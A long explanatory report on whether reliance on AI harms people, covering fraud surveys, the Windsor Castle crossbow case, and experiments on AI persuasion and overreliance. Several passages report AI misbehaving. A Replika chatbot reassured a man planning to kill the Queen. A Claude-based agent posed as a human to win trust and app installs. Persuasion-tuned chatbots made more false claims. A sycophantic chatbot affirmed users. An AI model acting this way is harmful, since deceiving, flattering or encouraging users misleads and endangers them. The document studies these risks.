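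An academic study of a more relevant question suggests the opposite. *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect of Financial Knowledge Miscalibration* (2026) uses a 2024 survey of 25,539 American adults. About 3,700 of them believed that someone had tried to defraud them in the past year and said whether they had lost money. Of these people, about 45% had. In this group, people interested in getting financial advice from AI had about 40% lower odds of having lost money than those who were not, after adjustments for income, employment and other differences.

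This advantage was smaller among people who rated their financial knowledge higher than their test scores justified. The researchers conclude that overconfident people who are willing to use AI may be at particularly high risk. However, their published estimates imply that even very overconfident people did no worse if they were open to AI advice. The advantage would disappear only if someone's self-rating exceeded their test score by about 3.4 standard deviations, roughly the largest gap the scales allow.

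This doesn't show that AI protects people from fraud. The people who were interested in AI may simply have been better with technology, and some victims may have lost interest in AI advice after losing money. The survey also measured interest rather than use, at a time when few people had much experience of financial advice from AI. It asked about losses only if people believed that someone had tried to defraud them, so it missed victims who never noticed. But if trust in AI made people much easier to defraud, we would not expect the people most open to its advice to have lost money less often.

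### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

Chail had spent much of that December exchanging messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes some of the messages. When Chail asked on 13 December whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot said it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

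Chail's plan was already months old when he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it early that year, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, partly to get close to the royal family, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence commented on the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought he would have been particularly vulnerable to it because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, a prosecution expert, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions.

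Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence and had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not a product of it. He reduced the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder, and did not find that the chatbot had caused the offence.

The chatbot also played a part in Chail's decision to stop. When Chail told it on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this reply while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to approach the officer. Hilliard treated Chail's accounts with caution but accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

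The case suggests that a chatbot can reassure someone who already intends to commit a crime. Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations, in which Claude mostly confirmed what people already suspected, but the harms they described were things like ended relationships and angry messages rather than crimes.

Court cases, however many there are, can't show whether chatbots increase crime overall, because there is usually no trial when a chatbot talks someone out of an attack. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to know how often people tell chatbots about violent plans, how the chatbots respond, and what those people do next compared with similar people who told a friend or nobody. AI companies have records of the conversations, but they rarely learn what happened afterwards.

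### When the scammer is an AI

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text message, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

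In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), 22 of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study. Ten of those 22 (46%) installed the app that the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the one that the human recommended. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007).

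The result for the apps is less certain. Because the same people received both requests, a standard exact test would find the difference between ten installs and four statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app it said it had written, and some people may find it harder to refuse a friend who wants help with a project.

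According to the paper, the human partners were people from a university who had six hours of training, though Greenberg writes that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice. The experiment shows that an AI can win people's trust over a week of texting, but not that it does this better than a professional criminal.

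It also has little to do with relying on AI. The volunteers trusted someone they thought was human, so being suspicious of chatbots would not have protected them, and a person who has never used AI could fall for the same scam.

Criminals already use AI in this way, but mostly as an aid. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations in late 2024 and 2025, and all of them said they used ChatGPT daily, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said AI still cost more than trafficked workers' labour. AI companies may also make such scams harder. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model in the experiment is no longer available and that a newer one, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including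 the request for money, whereas they had tested only the friendly conversation beforehand.

### Why rising fraud totals can't show that people are more credulous

Reported fraud is growing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, says people reported losing about $16 billion in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. The FBI, which keeps a separate count of internet crime, recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26%, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

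The growth in complaints began years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A chart in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows that complaints rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 791,790 in 2020. They then rose much more slowly, by 27%, to 1,008,597 in 2025.

For 2025, the FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints. Losses in those complaints were $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The true shares may be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. But these figures cover criminals' use of AI and don't show whether the victims relied on chatbots. They also can't show a trend yet, because 2025 was the first year with a separate figure.

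Total losses from scams depend on how many people scammers approach, what share of them pay, and how much each victim loses. Only the share who pay depends directly on how credulous people are. If AI let scammers contact twice as many people, but people grew warier and the share who pay fell by a fifth, the number of victims would still rise by 60% (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). Even an increase in the share who pay would not prove that people had become more credulous, because the scams might have become more convincing.

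The totals also depend on how many victims report their losses. Law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% do, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. If that share rose from 4% to 5%, reported losses would rise by 25% without any increase in fraud. The FTC's total rose by the same percentage in 2025.

Surveys about fear of AI crime don't show whether trusting AI leads to more crime either. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports on a survey of 6,292 Australian adults, conducted for the Australian Institute of Criminology in July and August 2024. About half (49.7%) were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 18.7% thought this was likely within a year. Voce and colleagues think people probably overestimate the risk.

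Respondents who had used more than three kinds of AI app were less worried about AI crime than the others. People who worry about AI may avoid it, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people drop their guard. The survey also counted a wide range of apps as AI. Half of the respondents had used map and navigation apps, the most common kind, while 22% had used chatbots. People who aren't worried about AI crime can also still be careful, for example by checking every message from a stranger.

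Researchers could test whether relying on AI makes people easier to defraud by recording how much a large group uses chatbots and then following its members for several years. They would need to count both the scam attempts each person received and the losses, preferably from bank and phone records, because people forget attempts and may be ashamed to report losses. This would at least show whether heavy AI use came before the fraud, though heavy users might still differ from others in ways the researchers had not measured.

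Randomly assigning people to use AI or go without it would deal with that problem, but fraud is too rare for a small trial. If 5% of people lose money in a year, as in Visa's British survey, a trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth. Simulated scams would be more practical. Many employers already send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Researchers could send the same set of fake scams and genuine messages to people with and without AI, and repeat the test each year with new participants. Because the messages would stay the same, a change in how many people fell for them could not come from scammers getting better.

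## Is there evidence that reliance on AI contributes to democratic backsliding?

Some voters get political information from chatbots, and a chatbot with instructions to persuade them can change their attitudes. There is little evidence that this has changed election results, and none of the experiments measured whether it weakens courts, parliaments or the press. For reliance on AI to cause backsliding by way of voters, several things would have to happen in turn:

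1. People take political information from AI.
2. Their beliefs or attitudes change because of it.
3. They vote differently, or put up with abuses of power that they would otherwise have opposed.
4. Courts, legislatures, the media or elections become weaker as a result.

### How researchers measure backsliding

The best-known measurements of democratic backsliding come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts assess countries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the project's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index combines the quality of elections, including whether parties and the media can operate freely, with limits on the government, such as independent courts, an effective legislature and respect for civil liberties. Experts can consider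 things that official statistics miss, such as pressure on journalists, but they may share biases.

The world's average score has fallen by every measure in the table, though by different amounts.

| How countries count towards the average | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% |

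Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Governments in 32 of the 44 were censoring the media, and 30 were repressing civil society. The US democracy score fell by 24% in one year, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. The steepest US decline was in Congress's power to constrain the president, while the scores for elections stayed stable. Much of the index therefore measures what governments do once in office, which voters influence only indirectly.

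### Who asks AI about politics?

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look into current affairs or political issues in the run-up to the election. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

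The 13% probably overstates how many people used AI to help them decide how to vote, because people look into current affairs for many other reasons. When the researchers asked people where they had got political information in the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. The 13% and 9% figures would probably both be higher now, since more people use chatbots than in 2024.

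Most of those who had used chatbots for politics thought the information was accurate (87%) and the chatbot neutral (62%). About 40% said it had influenced their voting intentions, but most of them said it had encouraged them to vote, which is unlikely to threaten democracy.

Many political conversations with AI have little to do with elections. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and working on documents account for 89.5% of what users do in political conversations. These conversations cover taxes, courts and state services as well as parties and wars.

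### What people learn when they look things up

Luettgau and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), using either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated true and false statements about all four. Researching a topic made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. In the study's statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by only 0.02.

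This does not quite prove that chatbots and search are equally effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the margin of error runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

Other studies have found similar results. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative American experiments in which people learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* tests a chatbot that answered questions about Californian ballot measures using the state's official voter guide. People who used it answered in-depth questions better than people who read the guide online, and were less overconfident.

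Luettgau and colleagues also measured people's trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and detected no difference between the effects of chatbots and search. This is some evidence that AI does not make people more credulous in general, but participants spent only about 18 minutes on their research.

In further experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o. This is surprising, since sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. People looking up facts may be harder to influence than people discussing their opinions.

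The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for people who look up facts with an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring about AI built to win arguments.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion so far. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with an AI that tried to persuade them of one side, and rated their agreement again. Across 707 issues, agreement typically moved about 9 points out of 100 toward the AI's side compared with a control group. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written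 message.

The table shows how much various changes to the AI added to its effect.

| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person it was talking to | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Sending whichever of at least 12 possible replies another model rated most persuasive (open models only) | 2.3 |
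| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Personal information made little difference here, although many people worry about AI that tailors propaganda to each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the result of the much larger study.

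The changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. In these conditions, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, who worked on the study, explained in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that an AI pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones.

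The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest AI might therefore persuade people nearly as well, if there is enough true evidence for its side.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Rand and other colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds about candidates in the American election of 2024 and in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. People rated the candidates, talked to a chatbot that supported one of them, and rated them again. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the shifts among people who had favoured the other side:

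- In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points out of 100 towards her, about four times the effect of adverts that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.
- A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.
- In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

The American experiment had about 2,300 participants, the Canadian one 1,530 and the Polish one 2,118. Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 people in the American experiment changed how they intended to vote, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He also pointed out that these were intentions, not actual votes. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates.

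Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Being in a study also gave them a reason to keep reading arguments for a candidate they disliked, whereas many voters outside a study would stop.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

A good human advocate might persuade people as much as AI does in an experiment, so a large effect does not by itself show that AI is unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with people of varying skill, including elite debaters. The elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were texting with a person or an AI.

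| Persuader | Shift in attitudes (points out of 100) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance.

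The AI's advantage probably came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests AI would lose much of its lead in a spoken debate, because nobody can make 37 factual claims in a few spoken turns.

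People were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This supports the claim that people accept wrong information from AI, but the experiments did not test whether people were better at spotting falsehoods from the human persuaders.

### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American candidate experiment, about a third remained.

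In the 2026 study, the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up. If the effects had kept fading at their first-month rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so a small part of the change may be lasting.

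A campaign could avoid the fading by reaching voters just before an election, but it would still have to get them to talk to a chatbot.

### From a changed attitude to a changed vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading people with chatbots. In two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts, on issues such as the minimum wage. The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside an experiment. They spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the AI. They assumed that a conversation persuades 5% of people in the long run, as in their first experiment, which gives $74 for each person persuaded (3.68 ÷ 0.05). Paying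 people to take part lowered the cost to $48–53.

The estimate for ordinary video adverts was $100. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports nearly the same figures from the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

Whether chatbots are cheaper than adverts depends on how much of the adverts' effect is assumed to survive in real life, where people pay less attention to them than in an experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. With 14%, adverts would cost only about $7 per person persuaded. The researchers made no such reduction for chatbots, although they acknowledge that people in the experiment may have been easier to persuade than ordinary voters.

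A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who changed their mind about a policy, such as college fees for undocumented immigrants. Many of these people would still have voted for the same party.

Few people want to talk to a political chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw an advert offering a dollar for a conversation, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues tested older models than the ones that beat the debaters, but better arguments can only persuade people who start a conversation.

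The best evidence that AI persuasion affects behaviour comes from charity donations. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When people got another bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

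A rough calculation shows how much AI might shift an election. Suppose that 13% of voters discuss the election with a chatbot, that every chatbot supports the same candidate, and that 4% of these conversations change someone's intended vote, as in the American experiment. If a third of the effect remains on election day, about 0.17% of voters switch (0.13 × 0.04 × ⅓). With the one-in-ten figure from Canada and Poland, about 0.43% switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by twice that share, or about 0.3 or 0.9 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but it is smaller than the gap of about 1.8 points in Poland's 2025 presidential election.

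The estimate is too high in one respect, because ordinary chatbots do not all campaign for the same candidate. But it could be too low in others, because more people use chatbots now and some discuss politics with them repeatedly.

### Did AI change the elections of 2024?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. Their review finds that AI did not have the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections, which many commentators had expected it to flood with convincing falsehoods. They also find that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

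This is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it cannot rule out small effects, because a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point would not have been visible in the results. Simon and Altay also published their review several months before the candidate experiments appeared, and it deals mostly with people who use AI to influence voters, not with voters who rely on AI for answers. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking this for stability.

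Even if AI changed an election result, that would not necessarily weaken democracy. Voters can switch from one democratic party to another without changing the courts or the press. The persuasion experiments mostly measured views on policies and candidates. They did not test whether AI makes people more willing to accept a government that ignores a court ruling or closes a newspaper, which would be more relevant to backsliding.

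### Linking AI to weaker institutions

Showing that reliance on AI weakens institutions would be difficult. Researchers could compare changes in V-Dem's yearly democracy scores between countries where people rely on AI a lot and countries where they don't, but these countries also differ in wealth, education and internet access, all of which could affect democracy. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the latest scores cover only three full years since then, which is too short a period to show an effect that takes ten years to build up.

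The timing also counts against AI as a main cause. The averages peaked between 2000 and 2012, well before chatbots, so AI cannot have started the decline. AI could still have worsened the decline since 2022. To show this, researchers would need evidence that democracy declined faster than it would have without AI, and that it declined more where people relied more on AI.

Voters may also accept backsliding knowingly. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked whether Americans support democracy strongly enough to deter politicians from acting undemocratically. Participants chose between imaginary candidates, some of whom took positions that violated democratic principles. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of the results, *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding?*, only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles above their party or policy preferences.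 The researchers had told participants what each candidate stood for, so false information does not explain why some chose an undemocratic candidate.

A voter can know that a president is weakening the courts and still think that lower taxes or stricter immigration rules are worth it. If most voters accept this trade, making them harder to fool would do little to protect democracy.

Credulity could still contribute, because people may accept abuses by their own side if they wrongly believe the other side is planning worse, and an AI could strengthen that belief. Graham and Svolik found that voters were less willing to punish undemocratic candidates when politics was more polarised. A chatbot that made people's views more extreme might therefore make them more tolerant of abuses without telling them anything false. The evidence for this is mixed, as Luettgau and colleagues found no extra effect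 from a sycophantic chatbot.

### Slow effects from repeated use

Most experiments measure the effect of a single conversation, but people may talk to the same chatbot for years. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves their attitude by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change remains a month later. The change would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation (10 ÷ (1 − 0.4)) and about 7 points just before the next. Regular conversations could therefore maintain a change that would fade after a single one. This assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely because people will have heard many of the arguments before.

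It also assumes that a chatbot keeps pushing people's views in the same direction. In the experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people became slightly more progressive after researching the four topics, by the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Any additional slant in ordinary 2024 chatbots was apparently too weak to detect.

### A few companies and the governments that regulate them

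Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that if everyone has access to equally persuasive AI, power may go to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Many people already depend on the same few chatbots, so one company's decision could affect millions of conversations.

Governments could put pressure on those companies. Media censorship is the most common tactic among the governments that Nord and colleagues describe as becoming less democratic, and a government that already controls newspapers has an obvious reason to want control over chatbots' answers about it. This could work even if citizens were not unusually credulous, because they would have good reason to trust a chatbot about the government if it had been accurate about everything else.

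This kind of control has some limits. People may notice an openly partisan chatbot and discount its arguments, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests. But a chatbot that failed to mention a corruption scandal might look neutral. Persuasive AI is also not limited to a few companies. In the 2025 study, choosing the most persuasive replies made a small open model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This would help opposition groups and small charities as well as propagandists.

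### Officials who rely on chatbots

Reliance on AI could also affect institutions without changing how anyone votes, because officials use chatbots too. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, which is no more a threat to democracy than asking an adviser for one.

The risk is greater if several institutions rely on the same system. Courts, parliaments and auditors can restrain a government partly because they reach their own conclusions about what it does. If a ministry drafts a law with a chatbot, and parliamentary staff and judges' clerks then examine it with the same chatbot, all of them may miss the same flaw. Officials' expertise may not prevent this, since experience did not protect pilots from automation bias and a busy clerk has as much reason as anyone to accept a fluent summary.

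The experiments on political persuasion recruited members of the public, so they provide no evidence about how often officials make such mistakes. Backsliding caused by such mistakes would also be unusual, since nobody would have to intend it. Most of the governments that Nord and colleagues describe are deliberately censoring the media.

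## What reduces misplaced trust in AI?

Anything that puts people off AI altogether will make them accept fewer of its wrong answers, so a good remedy must also leave them accepting most of its right ones. By that standard, asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has had the most promising results so far. Warnings, confidence scores and explanations have mostly helped less. Rewards and feedback helped with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but people who ask chatbots real questions rarely get either.

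### Why people use answers they doubt

The simplest remedy is a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, that warning made no detectable difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes the trial in a review of 18 studies. The review mainly concerns chatbots that give information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot. Few researchers have studied these chatbots directly.

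Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) and verification (checking it against another source). By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it without checking, or checked it and missed the mistake.

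People can have sensible reasons for using an answer they doubt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has given the wrong opening hours for a shop, and a wasted trip would take half an hour. Using the answer unchecked wastes three minutes on average (0.1 × 30), so a five-minute check would take longer than the time it saves. Sometimes an answer is hard to check, or the user has no better information. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

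People have another reason to accept a chatbot's answer when it comes under an organisation's name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer could reasonably take the chatbot's answer as the airline's own.

More specific warnings may work better. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, describing where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

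### Answering first

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt people's habit of accepting an AI's suggestions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Under the three forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs and pooled their results.

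Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice. In the main comparison, 148 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They read the AI's recommendations, half of which were wrong, either before or after recording their own answer. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong advice was to call on students at random, because the student's silence supposedly showed low engagement.

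| | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, suggestion shown straight away | 64% | about 72% |
| Meals, cognitive forcing | 48% | about 67% |
| Teachers, AI's recommendation first | 47% | 66% |
| Teachers, own answer first | 26% | 65% |

(The meal figures are for choosing the ingredient to replace. Those for right advice are estimates from overall scores. The teachers' figures count cases in which they chose both the plan and the reason that the AI recommended.)

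In the meal experiment, forcing kept people from following some wrong suggestions, but it also seems to have kept them from following some right ones. As a result, they chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, people followed 26% of the wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

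Yan's results are better, because the teachers who answered first rejected many more wrong recommendations and followed almost as many right ones. When the advice was wrong, they did about as well as teachers who had no AI. But the margin of error for right advice is wide enough to allow a loss of roughly 12 percentage points, so answering first could still do harm when the AI is right.

Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer might work because it gives people something to compare the AI's answer with, though Yan did not test this explanation. A chatbot that asks guiding questions before giving its view might have a similar effect.

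Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference in the complete meal decision. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

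Another version shows people the AI's answer only when it contradicts their own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who saw wrong advice this way kept their correct answer 84% of the time. But when the advice was right, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time, and their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who always saw the advice.

### Showing how sure the AI is

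An AI can also display an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw a small language model's verdict and a certainty score, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty score above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower score.

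People followed the score even though it could not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Showing a score could make a confidently wrong AI more misleading.

Even an informative score might not help much if people responded to it this weakly. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers. It is highly certain of 80, of which 4 are wrong, and less certain of 20, of which 8 are wrong. At the rates Warren and colleagues found, people would use about 60% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. They would use nearly half of the less certain answers, even though those are eight times as likely to be wrong.

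The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment with 400 participants in which Bo and colleagues tested highlighting the words a model was unsure of, showing a permanent disclaimer, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some versions. But they generally didn't help people decide when to rely on the AI, and in some conditions people became more confident after deciding badly.

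### Explanations or evidence?

A fluent explanation can make an AI's wrong answer look better supported without making it easier to check, though designers often hope explanations will expose mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

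The effort of checking may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, an explanation that points to the relevant line of a contract can make checking quick, but a summary of the whole contract leaves the reader with nearly as much work as before.

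Warren and colleagues made checking easy by putting two evidence documents in the same window as each claim. One group saw the AI's verdict and certainty score with no explanation. A second group also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
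| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only about 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. But explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since people who were given no explanation opened all the evidence more often (83%) than people who were given one (55–57%).

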